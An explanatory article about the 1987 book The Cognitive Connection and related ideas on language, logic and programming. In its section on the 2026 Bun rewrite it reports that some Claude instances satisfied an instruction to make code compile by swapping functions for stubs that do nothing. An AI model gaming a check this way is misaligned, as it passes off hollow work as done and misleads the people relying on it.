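# The Cognitive Connection (1987) by Howard Levine and Howard Rheingold

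## What the book is and what is known of it

*The Cognitive Connection: Thought and Language in Man and Machine* is a popular book about language, logic and computers by the science writers Howard Levine and Howard Rheingold. Prentice Hall Press of New York published it in 1987. The publisher's one-sentence synopsis, still on the bookseller Blackwell's page for the book, lists three subjects: the differences between natural language and programming languages, mathematical logic, and the future of computer programming.

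A natural language is one that people grow up speaking, such as English. A programming language is an artificial language with fixed rules, used to write instructions for a computer; BASIC and Pascal were familiar ones when the book appeared. Mathematical logic, also known as formal logic, is the study, using symbols, of which conclusions follow from which premises by their form alone.

Levine and Rheingold's *The Cognitive Connection* was a hardback for the general market, priced at $19.95 according to the Papua New Guinea University of Technology's catalog. East Carolina University's catalog lists 20 pages of front matter followed by 276 pages, with illustrations. The bibliography fills pages 261 to 267 and there is an index, so the main text runs to about 260 pages.

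Sources differ on whether the book dates from 1986 or 1987. Library records give a copyright date of 1987, but Rheingold's biography in the Institute for the Future's *What We Do* gives 1986, as does the introduction to his own website, which the blog post *Mind Amplifiers* reproduces. This may be because the book was already well under way by mid-1986. Catalogers opened its record on June 6 of that year, and an author could easily remember it as a 1986 book. It may even have reached shops that autumn, since publishers often print the coming year's date on books released late in the year. The safer date to cite is 1987.

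Very little else about the book's contents is publicly available. No table of contents has been found, nor any review from 1986 to 1988, and Open Library's entry for *The Cognitive Connection* has no description or reader reviews. This account therefore relies on the synopsis, the library records and one reader's note. The reading list in Cat's Eye Technologies' *Philosophy Books* points to a scan on the Internet Archive, which readers can probably borrow.

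The reader's note, from the same reading list, is an undated, three-sentence comment by cpressey in *Commentary by cpressey on Philosophy works*. According to the note, the book opens with a disclaimer that it contains at least one error, which cpressey considers "a giant understatement". In cpressey's view, the book is "riddled with errors, but has a great attitude". The note gives no examples, so the errors could be misprints, slips in logic or historical mistakes, and no other opinion is available for comparison. The note is a reason for caution with the book's details, but hardly a settled judgment on it.

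The disclaimer may be a logician's joke. If every other statement in the book is true, then the warning of an error is false, because there is no error. But a false warning is itself an error, which makes the warning true, and this contradicts the conclusion that it is false. The warning can be true without contradiction only if the book has a mistake elsewhere. Philosophers discuss a related puzzle called the preface paradox, in which an author believes each sentence of a book but also believes that a book of that length must contain a mistake. Those beliefs cannot all be true. Authors also apologize for errors out of modesty, and cpressey does not say whether Levine and Rheingold intended a joke.

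In the same note, cpressey mentions that the book touches on some of the odder beliefs people have held about logic and language, such as the "logic machines" of Ramon Llull. Llull was a thirteenth-century Majorcan philosopher who drew sets of rotating discs that let a user combine a short list of basic concepts in every possible way. The synopsis leaves out this historical side of the book's interest in logic.

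### The authors

Levine and Rheingold had already written one book together, *Talking Tech: A Conversational Guide to Science and Technology*, which William Morrow published in 1982 at 324 pages. Libraries class it under the terminology of science and of technology. A Quill edition followed in 1983, and Open Library also lists a paperback dated October 1989. Open Library has two entries for *The Cognitive Connection* as well, but both are for the 1987 Prentice Hall book and have the same ISBN. The second seems to exist only because somebody mistyped the subtitle. There is no sign of a paperback or revised edition of *The Cognitive Connection*.

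Levine is much harder to trace than Rheingold. Library catalogs list both of their joint books under "Levine, Howard, 1947-", with the birth year added to distinguish Levine from others of the same name. The same heading covers Levine's *Life Choices* (1986), about the life and death decisions that modern medicine creates, which Simon and Schuster published while *The Cognitive Connection* was in preparation. Neither the catalogs nor the biographies of Rheingold mention Levine's training or occupation.

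It is also unclear who wrote what. Rheingold's name comes first on *Talking Tech* and Levine's on *The Cognitive Connection*. Levine may have done more of the work on the second book, or the two may have taken turns being listed first.

More is known about Rheingold, mostly from a jaunty autobiographical note that several organizations reprint. In the Institute for the Future's version, Rheingold "fell into the computer realm from the typewriter dimension in 1981" and connected the computer to a telephone line in 1983. Catalogers had opened the record for *Talking Tech* by September 1, 1981, so Rheingold's first book with Levine dates from the very end of the typewriter years. The second, *The Cognitive Connection*, came after Rheingold had spent several years among computer researchers. Rheingold's later reputation rests mostly on books about virtual reality and online communities, published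 in the early 1990s.

The main work from the years between the two joint books was Rheingold's *Tools for Thought* (1985), a history of the people who wanted computers to "amplify thought and communication". In it, Rheingold thanks Levine and fifteen other people for help with conceiving and writing the book. He lists them in nearly alphabetical order without explaining what each person contributed, so the acknowledgment is evidence of little more than that the two stayed in touch.

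The idea behind *Tools for Thought* is augmentation, which means using computers to extend what people can think and do rather than building machines to think for them. Doug Engelbart, the engineer whose work got Rheingold interested in the subject, set out the program in a 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect: A Conceptual Framework*. The report describes a whole way of working rather than "isolated clever tricks that help in particular situations". This way of working combines hunches and trial and error with powerful concepts, "streamlined terminology and notation", good methods and electronic aids. Because Engelbart's list includes language as well as machines, the idea could naturally have led Rheingold from *Tools for Thought* to a book on language, though no statement by him confirms this.

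### Computers, the mind or philosophy

Libraries classify the book in computer science, under programming languages, though its subtitle, "thought and language in man and machine", might suggest psychology or artificial intelligence. Its Library of Congress number is QA76.7 and its Dewey number is 005.13, both of which are for programming languages. The full record has two subject headings, "Programming languages (Electronic computers)" and "Linguistics", but none for thought.

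The Papua New Guinea catalog also lists items similar to The Cognitive Connection, nearly all of them about computer languages, including a guide to programming languages for the perplexed, a textbook on defining what programs mean, and a book about querying databases in ordinary English. Software presumably compiled the list from the headings, so it adds no independent opinion, but it gives a fair idea of which books are shelved near this one.

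The classification is limited evidence of what the book contains. A printed book can be shelved in only one place, so its shelf number records a choice among several reasonable ones. A cataloger who opened the record in June 1986 may well have worked from a title page and a publisher's description, without the finished book. The synopsis agrees with the classification, since programming figures in two of its three subjects, but if both draw on the same publicity material, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

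Others have classified the book differently. The Malaysian library entry lists it only under "Man", and Cat's Eye Technologies lists it under philosophy, logic and programming languages. In his autobiographical note, as it appears in Edge's *Howard Rheingold*, Rheingold traces both books with Levine, along with books on creativity and lucid dreaming, to an early interest in "the powers of the human mind". He places *Tools for Thought* later, as the start of a different interest in "computers as mind-amplifiers". By that account, *The Cognitive Connection* is a book about the mind in which computers are incidental.

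The grouping is loose, though. It also includes *Talking Tech*, a guide to technical vocabulary, and it lists *The Cognitive Connection* before *Tools for Thought*, which was published first. It is better evidence of how Rheingold later organized a varied list of books than of what this one contains. A book that compares English with programming languages and discusses the history of logic could easily fit any of these categories.

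Rheingold does not seem to have regarded it as a major work. An early home page of his has a version of the same note that leaves out both of his books with Levine, and his biography on the site of the Bootstrap Institute, Engelbart's organization, lists *The Cognitive Connection* among "other books", well below *Tools for Thought*. But it had not been forgotten by 1991, when Publishers Weekly, reviewing his new book *Virtual Reality*, identified him as "coauthor of Cognitive Connection" and did not mention *Tools for Thought*.

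### Cognitive science for general readers

In 1987 the word "cognitive" in the title called to mind cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychology, linguistics, computer science, philosophy, anthropology and neuroscience. The field had only recently found a wide readership, and its unity was still in some doubt. In a 1988 book on mind, language and machines, Michael L. Johnson quotes the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who called the field "a confederation of disciplines" and compared it to six subjects in search of a synthesis.

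The psychologist Howard Gardner had published a popular history of the field, *The Mind's New Science*, in October 1985, and it is a good guide to what such a book was then expected to cover. According to a Kirkus review that September, Gardner begins in the late 1940s, when behaviorism (the school that confined psychology to observable behavior) was losing influence and researchers from several fields had begun to talk to one another. The computer soon became their common tool. The founding figures in this early period include the mathematicians John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Gardner then covers the six disciplines one at a time, with Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy representing artificial intelligence and Noam Chomsky representing linguistics.

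The last part of Gardner's book covers then-current research, some of which used computers to simulate vision. Other work tried to show by experiment that mental images are real, that the brain's wiring may fix how people classify colors, and that people reason illogically in predictable ways. That last finding matters for any book that covers both "thought" and logic, because it means that rules of valid inference do not by themselves describe how people think.

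According to Kirkus, researchers in the 1960s boasted of how well computers would come to model the human brain. By 1985, when Gardner was writing, that optimism had faded, and several of the disciplines had given up simple comparisons between brain and computer. Two years later, The Cognitive Connection returned to the comparison, with "man and machine" in its subtitle, after specialists had learned to handle it with care. It is unclear from the synopsis whether Levine and Rheingold were as careful.

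Judging by its synopsis, *The Cognitive Connection* was much narrower than Gardner's book. The synopsis doesn't mention neuroscience, anthropology or vision, although a sentence of twenty words would have had to leave out a good deal. The book is closer to what Gardner recommended for the future, which was that researchers regroup by topic instead of by discipline, so that philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists interested in language would work on it together. Its topic is language, which it approaches through linguistics, logic and programming.

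## Human language, programming language and logic

### Ambiguity, context and error

A person who says "I saw the man with the telescope" may have looked through a telescope at a man, or may have seen a man who was carrying one. Every word means the same thing in both cases. The difference is in how the words group together, which linguists show with brackets:

- I [saw the man] [with the telescope]. The speaker used the telescope.
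- I saw [the man with the telescope]. The man had it.

Listeners seldom notice the choice because context settles it. If the speaker is an astronomer describing a night's work, listeners will probably pick one reading, and if the next sentence is "He was setting it up on the lawn", they will pick the other. If "beard" replaces "telescope", the grammar still allows both groupings, but nobody considers the one in which the beard is an instrument for seeing. Listeners rule it out using knowledge about beards that no grammar of English contains.

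The expression 2 + 3 × 4 has the same problem. Adding first gives (2 + 3) × 4, which is 20, and multiplying first gives 2 + (3 × 4), which is 14. Common sense can't decide between them. Mathematicians settled the matter with a precedence rule that puts multiplication before addition, and most programming languages follow it. In those languages the answer is 14, and a programmer who wants 20 has to write the parentheses. The rule is only a convention. Smalltalk, a language from the 1970s, evaluates such expressions from left to right and gives 20. Either rule works as long as it gives each expression exactly one grouping and the programmer knows which rule applies.

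Programming languages do use context, but of a narrower kind. In many of them a plus sign adds two numbers but joins two pieces of text, so that "2" + "3" gives "23". The language's definition lays down in advance which of these will happen, and the computer never has to guess what the programmer probably had in mind. (Real languages fall a little short of this. The definition of C, for instance, leaves the order of some steps to whoever writes the compiler, the program that translates C for the machine.)

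Errors also have different effects in human and programming languages. A reader of "I saw teh man with telescope" repairs it without effort, because English is redundant and carries more clues than a reader needs. A programmer who types "totl" for "total" will, in many languages, get an error message and no result. Worse, many versions of BASIC in the 1980s treated "totl" as a new variable with the value zero and went on to produce a wrong answer.

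The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979), in *On the Foolishness of "Natural Language Programming"*, saw error messages as real progress. Machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out directly, has almost no redundancy, so a slip easily produces another legitimate instruction. Higher-level languages restored some redundancy, so many silly mistakes led to an error message instead of a wrong result. Dijkstra noted that some programmers found the error messages more annoying than the wrong results. But a computer will still carry out an instruction that makes no sense if it is correctly formed.

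### How logic removes ambiguity

"Every student read a book" is ambiguous in a way that brackets around the words do not bring out. Perhaps each student read some book or other, or perhaps there was one book that they all read. Predicate logic, the branch of formal logic that deals with "every" and "some", has a separate formula for each. It needs these symbols:

- Student(x) means "x is a student", Book(y) means "y is a book", and Read(x, y) means "x read y".
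- ∀x means "for every x".
- ∃y means "there is at least one y such that".
- → means "if … then", and ∧ means "and".

The some-book-or-other reading is:

∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y)))

In words: for everything there is, if it is a student, then there is a book that it read. The same-book reading has the same parts in a different order:

∃y (Book(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Read(x, y)))

In words: there is a book such that everything that is a student read it.

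Suppose a class has two students, Ana, who read only *Dracula*, and Ben, who read only *Emma*. The formula for "each student read at least one book" is then true, but the formula for "there is a book that every student read" is false. The second formula can't be true when the first is false, because if both students had read *Dracula*, each would have read a book.

The position of ∃ affects the meaning of a formula, much as the position of parentheses does in arithmetic. In the some-book-or-other formula, ∃ comes inside the part governed by ∀, so the book may vary from student to student. In the same-book formula, ∃ comes first, so the book is the same for every student. Logicians call the part of a formula that a symbol governs its scope. A person still has to decide which reading the speaker intended before translating the sentence, but the resulting formula has only one reading.

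Dijkstra thought this benefit was enormous. He argued that Greek mathematics stalled because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that modern civilization became possible only with the designed symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. He also wrote that such symbols let schoolchildren do what once took a genius. The example of schoolchildren is a good argument, since long division is hard in Roman numerals. But his history is much too quick, because he covers some two thousand years in one sentence and considers no cause other than notation.

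### From Boole's algebra to circuits

George Boole, an English mathematician, turned logic into a kind of algebra in two books, published in 1847 and 1854. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "and" works like multiplication. Since 1 × 1 is 1 and any product that contains a 0 is 0, "A and B" is true only when A and B are both true.

In 1937 Claude Shannon, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed that the same algebra describes electrical switches. Current passes through two switches in a row only if both are closed, which is "and". If the switches are side by side on separate branches, current passes when either is closed, which is "or". With "not" added, these combinations are enough to do arithmetic. The table below shows the addition of two binary digits, A and B. XOR, short for "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of A and B is true.

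| A | B | A AND B (digit to carry) | A XOR B (digit to write down) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is 1 + 1 = 10, which is two in binary. A chain of such circuits, each also taking in the digit carried from its neighbor, adds numbers of any length. In a modern chip the switches are transistors. The output of one transistor can open or close others, so nobody has to touch them once the calculation starts.

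Circuits of this kind can also check the sentence about the students, as long as the class is small. Let AD be 1 if Ana read *Dracula* and 0 if not, and define AE, BD and BE the same way for Ana and *Emma*, Ben and *Dracula*, and Ben and *Emma*. If those are the only two books, the some-book-or-other reading becomes (AD or AE) and (BD or BE), while the same-book reading becomes (AD and BD) or (AE and BE). In the example, AD and BE are 1 and the others are 0, so the some-book-or-other circuit outputs 1 and the same-book circuit outputs 0. The circuits use "and" to express "every" and "or" to express "some". This works only for a finite list of people and books, which is one reason logicians also need ∀ and ∃.

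Neither the circuit nor the formula can supply the facts. For example, someone might argue that all planets have rings, Mars is a planet, and therefore Mars has rings. Logicians call this argument valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, but Mars has no rings, and the premise about all planets is false. Logic can check whether the conclusion follows, but astronomers have to check whether the premises are true. Programs have the same weakness. A payroll program with the wrong tax rate will get everyone's tax wrong even if its arithmetic is correct.

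### The future of programming, as of the mid-1980s

The classicist J. David Bolter (1984) described in *Daedalus* "an enormous gap" between the mathematics and symbolic logic that engineers had built computers to handle and the wide range of human skills. Programs could already play checkers and backgammon about as well as anyone and beat any amateur at chess. Artificial intelligence researchers found such games too mechanical and were writing programs to read stories and news reports and answer questions about them.

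Programming was on the machine's side of that gap, and there were several ideas for moving it closer to people. Bobrow and Stefik surveyed some of them in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence Programming* (*Science*, 1986). They began by observing that a program has to be understandable and easy to change as well as correct. They compared styles of language based on procedures (step-by-step instructions), objects (bundles of data with the operations that apply to them), logic, rules and constraints (relationships that the computer must keep true). In their view, each style reflects a different model of how to organize a program.

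The most conservative approach was to keep raising the level of programming languages. Fourth-generation languages let users state the result they wanted and left the steps to the computer. In SQL, a database language often included in this group, the line `SELECT name FROM students WHERE age > 20` produces a list of names without the user saying how to search the file. John Watt's *Applied Fourth Generation Languages* came out in 1987, the same year as *The Cognitive Connection*. These languages are easy to read partly because they do so little. SQL is good for querying tables but would be a poor choice for writing a chess program.

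Prolog was a more radical departure. Alain Colmerauer and colleagues in Marseille developed it in the early 1970s, and its name is short for "programming in logic". A Prolog program consists of facts and rules:

```
parent(ann, bob).
parent(bob, cara).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are facts: Ann is a parent of Bob, and Bob is a parent of Cara. The third is a rule, in which ":-" means "if", the comma between the two conditions means "and", and capital letters stand for anyone. So X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. A user can type grandparent(ann, Who) to ask whose grandparent Ann is. Prolog matches the question with the rule, setting X to Ann. It searches the facts for a child of Ann and finds Bob. It then searches for a child of Bob, finds Cara, and prints her name. The programmer described the family relationship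 but didn't have to write instructions for the search.

In practice the programmer has to think about how Prolog searches. Suppose the first rule for "ancestor" is that X is an ancestor of Z if X is an ancestor of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. This is true of families, but to apply the rule Prolog must first find an ancestor, which means applying the same rule again, and it repeats this until it runs out of memory. Swapping the two conditions and adding a simpler rule before this one fixes the problem, though the order makes no difference in logic. Prolog, like logic, can also reason validly from false premises. If somebody has entered the wrong father, it will derive the wrong grandfather.

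The remaining option was to give computers instructions in ordinary English. Databases were an obvious place to try this, since the questions people ask them are short and the subject is limited. Mark Wallace's *Communicating with Databases in Natural Language* (1984) is about this kind of system. Even these requests can be ambiguous, as in the telescope example. In "list the teachers and students over 30", the age limit could apply to both groups or only to the students.

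### Dijkstra's objection

Dijkstra had attacked the idea of programming in ordinary English before most of these systems existed. Its supporters reasoned that formal notation makes programming hard, so a computer that understood Dutch or English would take over some of the work. Dijkstra had two replies.

One assumption the supporters made was that there was a fixed amount of work to split between person and machine. But communication is work too, and a badly chosen means of communication can leave both with more to do than before. When a manager gives vague instructions, the employee has to keep asking questions and the manager has to keep answering them.

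The other reply was that formal notation itself helps. A formal text has to obey only a few simple rules, which exclude all sorts of nonsense that is hard to avoid in ordinary prose. Dijkstra thought that what people call the naturalness of their own language is the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He guessed that if computers had accepted only natural language from the start, computer scientists would have spent their time trying to develop a usable formal system from it, and might have needed a few thousand years. He ended with what he called a gut feeling that machines programmable in natural language would be as hard to build as to use.

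The argument is strongest against a computer that acts at once on one English sentence. It is weaker against a computer that can ask what the sentence meant, or try something and show the result, because people handle vague language the same way. Dijkstra did not discuss this possibility.

### A test case from 2026

Machines that accept instructions in ordinary language now exist, and they write a great deal of software. They were hard to build. One well-documented project can help show whether they are hard to use.

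Bun is a program that runs other programs written in JavaScript, the main language of web pages, and it has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release the computer's memory themselves. As a result, Bun had a steady stream of crashes and memory leaks. Sumner (2026) describes two main remedies in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. The team could adopt a style guide, which is a set of rules in English that programmers try to follow and reviewers try to enforce, or it could move to Rust, a language whose compiler automatically rejects many such mistakes. Sumner preferred compiler errors to a style guide, which is consistent with Dijkstra's view.

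Bun was difficult to convert because it consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to convert it by hand. He instead gave the job to Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and they finished the new version in 11 days in May 2026, at a cost of around $165,000 at list prices. The new version has since gone into everyday use. Willison (2026) found it in an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before that version's general release.

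The instructions were in English, but there were a lot of them. "Rewrite Bun in Rust" has several readings, much like "Every student read a book". It could mean replacing the program piece by piece or all at once, and copying the old design closely or rethinking it in the style of Rust. Sumner chose to replace everything at once and stay close to the original, then spent three hours with Claude working out a written guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust ones. Gergely writes in *What Can We Learn from Bun's Rapid Rust Rewrite with AI?* that the guide was 600 lines long and would make sense mainly to a Rust expert. A second document recorded how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust and two others checked it for faults.

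Even so, at least one instruction went wrong in just the way Dijkstra would have predicted. Sumner asked for all the crates, the units into which Rust programs are divided, to compile. Some copies of Claude met this request literally by replacing troublesome functions with stubs, which compile but do nothing. Sumner then added another rule in English, telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of excuses, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

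The tests made the request more precise. A test is a small piece of code that runs part of a program and compares the result with the right answer. An arithmetic test might be expect(2 + 3 * 4).toBe(14), which fails if the program produces 20. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions of Bun. They made 1,386,826 separate checks on one type of computer. A stub that compiles will fail a test that needs the function to do something. When the full set first ran on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 failed. Sumner merged the new version only after every test had passed on all six types of computer. He also checked that none had been skipped or deleted.

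"The same Bun as before" therefore meant, in practice, a program that passed those tests. The tests had gaps, so this definition did too, and 19 known faults got through, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but do different things. In one case, the old code used Zig's "assert" to check that something was true, and the check also happened to carry out a necessary step. Rust leaves its closest-looking command, "debug_assert!", out of the finished version of a program, so the step was left out too. The version that programmers use for testing worked properly. Translators make the same kind of mistake when they trust a word because it looks familiar, though here it happened between two completely formal languages.

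So Dijkstra was wrong about the labor, at least in this case. One engineer did what would have been three years of work in 11 days, mostly in English. Dijkstra was closer to the truth about precision. The English worked as well as it did because the engineer also had two formal texts, half a million lines of Zig that already defined what Bun did and a very large set of tests. Gergely similarly concludes that anyone who wants to copy the method will need an extremely robust set of tests and a motivated engineer who knows the code thoroughly.

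Most requests for software come with neither an old program to compare the new one with nor a set of tests. When someone asks an AI agent for a new booking system, the agent will often write the tests as well as the program. If it has misunderstood the request, it may well build the same misunderstanding into both, and then every test will pass.

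## Rheingold's view of computers as aids to thought

### Mind-amplifying machines

Rheingold wanted computers to do most of the adapting to people. In *Tools for Thought*, he wrote that "the burden of communication should be on the machine", and that if a computer is hard to use, the computer is stupid, not the user. Dijkstra, by contrast, wanted people to adapt to formal notation because he thought it improved their thinking.

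Rheingold hoped for computers he called "mind-amplifying machines". They would descend from the personal computers of 1985 and help people search, calculate, draw, try out ideas and talk to one another. The person would still supply the ideas. Rheingold didn't expect a machine to replace the human mind in the foreseeable future, and he thought the question of machine intelligence mattered less, for the time being, than learning to use a device that can imitate any other machine.

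Rheingold saw printing as a precedent for computers. Within a century of the invention of movable type, readers in Europe had grown from a privileged few to a large part of the population. He attributed this change much more to the knowledge people could now gain and the community that books created than to the presses. He expected computers to have a similar effect, perhaps a stronger one.

Rheingold's forecasts were uneven. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would join new electronic communities before the first-graders of 1985 left high school, around 1997. This was a very good guess, since the internet reached that size only two or three years later. He also wrote that within fifteen years a telephone would contain more computing power than the Defense Department could buy in 1985, which was far from true in 2000.

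The idea of using computers to amplify thought came from a few people outside the mainstream of computing. Two of the most important were J. C. R. Licklider and Doug Engelbart. Rheingold wrote a history because, he argued, nobody could tell where the technology was going without knowing what these people had wanted from it. He thought the stories that filled newspapers in the early 1980s, about teenagers who had founded industries in their garages, were good stories but poor explanations.

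### Licklider's division of labor

Licklider was a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studied hearing. In the spring and summer of 1957, he recorded what he did during working hours. Licklider (1960) reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that he had spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures. He then saw the answer in a few seconds.

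This is weak evidence. Licklider studied only himself, informally, and he said he hoped he wasn't typical. Some of the 85 percent may also have been useful thinking, since a person who plots points by hand has time to notice an unusual one. But his stronger complaint was that he often chose what to work on by whether the clerical work was manageable. If that is common, slow calculation not only takes up scientists' time but also keeps them from pursuing some questions.

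Licklider's remedy was to divide the work. The person would set the goals, suggest hypotheses, decide what counts as a good answer and judge the results. The computer would turn each hypothesis into a model, test it against data, and do the searching, converting and plotting. In the speech example, Licklider would ask how the six experiments compared, the computer would convert the figures and draw the curves, and he would use them to decide what to ask next. People would also handle very unlikely events, which programmers tend not to provide for. Licklider pointed out that such events, taken together, are often too probable to ignore.

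Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can survive without the other. He did not expect the partnership to last forever, and conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do much military thinking on their own by 1980, which left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

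Licklider therefore disagreed with artificial intelligence researchers mainly about what to do in the meantime. He wanted computers to do the scientist's clerical work. Rheingold drew the contrast more sharply, writing that the founders of AI were "more interested in replacing the scientist than the scientist's file clerk".

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* also discusses the difference between human and computer languages, the first subject in the synopsis of *The Cognitive Connection*. Licklider thought this difference might be the most serious obstacle to the partnership between people and computers. People give each other goals, but they have to give computers courses, meaning the exact steps in order. For example, nobody leaves Boston for Los Angeles with every turn written down. He saw two solutions: programs that work out their own steps toward a goal, and ready-made routines that a user could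 call by name and string together like words. Sumner's request to rewrite Bun in Rust was a goal in Licklider's sense, but the 600-line guide that went with it was partly a course.

Rheingold also considered Licklider important because he funded other researchers. In October 1962 Licklider took charge of computing research at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), where he began by supporting thirteen research groups. Two years later, according to Rheingold, the same office offered Engelbart's laboratory a million dollars for a computer system and about half a million a year to run the research.

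### Engelbart and the Whorfian hypothesis

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart treated people and their tools, language, methods and training as a single system, in which a small change to one part could alter all the rest. His example was an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that could copy lines from old drafts. Its owner would save some typing, but could also start putting down thoughts in any order and arranging them later. Working with more complicated ideas would then become practical, because reorganizing them would no longer mean retyping everything.

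He described the history of thought in four stages. At first, people could form concepts but had no symbols for them. Next, they learned to use symbols in their heads. A shepherd with 27 sheep who can count only has to remember the number, instead of what each sheep looks like. The third stage was to make marks outside the head, with a stick in sand or a pencil on paper. In the fourth, which he hoped to bring about, a computer would rearrange the marks.

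These stages led Engelbart to the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf. The Whorfian hypothesis holds that the language people use influences how they think. Engelbart stated it in a strong form, in which the structure of a language limits its speakers' view of the world. He then added what he called the Neo-Whorfian hypothesis, that the means people have for handling symbols outside their heads directly affect the development of both their language and their ability to do intellectual work.

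Arithmetic is probably the best example. A person who can do long sums quickly in Arabic numerals will attempt problems that a user of Roman numerals would avoid. Rheingold made this comparison when describing Engelbart's 1968 demonstration of on-screen editing, and Dijkstra praised mathematical symbols for much the same reason.

As a test, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. His writing became slower and less precise, he had to make the letters larger to go at any speed, and his arm got tired. He then asked how civilization would have developed if every pencil were like that. He thought people would have kept different records, organized trade and government differently, and written fewer long arguments.

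The brick shows that a bad tool makes writing harder, but it doesn't show what happens to language or thought over several generations. Engelbart assumed his hypothesis "for the sake of discussion" and didn't claim to have proved it. He also considered the objection that if people often need a concept that is awkward to express, their language will soon supply an easier way. He replied that English had changed far less since Shakespeare than life had. That is true of its grammar, but English has gained an enormous number of words, and scientists have added new notations. These notations fit Engelbart's hypothesis better than the grammar does.

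Whorf's original claim was still under discussion when *The Cognitive Connection* appeared. Hunt and Banaji (1988) offered a cognitive scientist's view of it in *The Whorfian Hypothesis Revisited*. They began with the Tower of Babel and said they did not think that people who had lost their common language would go on having the same thoughts in different words.

Rheingold changed Engelbart's four stages when he retold them. He based the second on speech and writing and the third on printing, but Engelbart had deliberately left communication out and meant the private marks a person makes while working something out. The change suits Rheingold, who was mainly interested in what happens when many people share a tool. It also makes the theory harder to test, because printing changed religion, trade and schooling as well as the way individuals think.

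Engelbart's hypothesis offers a more specific explanation of how *Tools for Thought* might have led to *The Cognitive Connection*. A programming language is both a language and a means of handling symbols outside the head. If Engelbart was right, using one should change how people think, and researchers had already begun to test that idea on children.

### Expert systems as colleagues

Rheingold's distinction between aids and replacements in *Tools for Thought* is hardest to apply to expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from rules collected from human specialists. Chapter 13 covers these programs and Avron Barr, a Stanford researcher who built them. Rheingold thought Barr's work might join the two camps.

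The best-known example was MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections. An invented rule can show how such a program works:

- If the patient has a high fever and a stiff neck, then meningitis is likely.

To find out whether meningitis is likely, the program looks for a rule with that conclusion and checks its conditions, much as Prolog did with Ann's grandchild. If it has no information about the patient's neck, it prompts the doctor for it. The doctor can also ask why it reached a conclusion, and the program displays the rules it used. Rheingold considered this exchange the most important part of an expert system because it lets the doctor see the reasoning and disagree with it.

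The evidence that MYCIN gave good advice was fairly strong for its narrow subject. Researchers at Stanford gave the program and eight physicians the same ten meningitis cases. Eight specialists from elsewhere then rated all the recommendations, along with the treatment the patients had received, without knowing which came from the program. They rated MYCIN highest. Rheingold likened this to Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by its answers. The Stanford study was more useful than Turing's test because its judges rated the advice itself, and a program can sound human while giving terrible advice. Rheingold also wrote that doctors made accurate diagnoses more often with MYCIN's help than before, but he gave no figures for this claim, which matters more to his argument than the ratings do.

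Rheingold thought that expert systems, like people, relied on rules of thumb. A program that checks every possibility soon has too many to check. With two choices at each step, there are 4 possibilities after two steps and 8 after three, but more than 18 billion billion after 64. Specialists ignore nearly all of them without thinking about it, and the builders of expert systems interviewed specialists to find out how. Rheingold used chess to show that calculation alone was not enough, which was a reasonable choice in 1985. But in 1997 a computer beat the world champion, largely by searching very fast, which showed that playing chess well required less human-like judgment than he supposed.

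An expert knows more facts than a novice, and can also judge an unfamiliar problem and pick out the details that matter. Rheingold thought expert systems had little of that ability and almost none of the general knowledge that everybody has about the world. He called the reasoning of the first ones "quite primitive", and Barr told him that artificial intelligence didn't exist yet.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought it absurd to suppose that anyone could capture the essence of a wise teacher by watching her work. Rheingold reported this objection fairly but left it unanswered, turning instead to Barr's agreement with Weizenbaum that AI raised ethical dangers. A partial answer might be that a program can be useful without capturing the whole person, as MYCIN could help choose antibiotics without having a bedside manner. This argument is much less convincing for teaching.

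Barr himself wanted to help people agree. Experts often contradict each other, so a program that satisfies one may annoy the next. Barr wanted the program to record such disagreements and help the experts locate them. Often they would discover that they were using the same word for different things, or had different goals. He hoped that diplomats and arms-control negotiators might one day use a similar assistant.

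For the near future, Rheingold saw expert systems as aids, meant to help human reasoning rather than outdo the brain. He was less sure about the longer term. He accepted that Barr's line of research might eventually produce machines that surpass people, and he thought even the boldest forecasters might be underestimating the next fifty or one hundred years. Elsewhere in the book, he wrote that it was up to people to decide whether computers would be "our masters, our servants, or our partners", and that as many citizens as possible should take part.

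### Children learning Logo

Before he worked on expert systems, Barr helped design a program that taught beginners BASIC. He told Rheingold that programmers hardly ever get the right answer the first time, so they learn to treat a mistake as a clue. Many teachers in the early 1980s hoped that children who learned to program would pick up this attitude and apply it everywhere.

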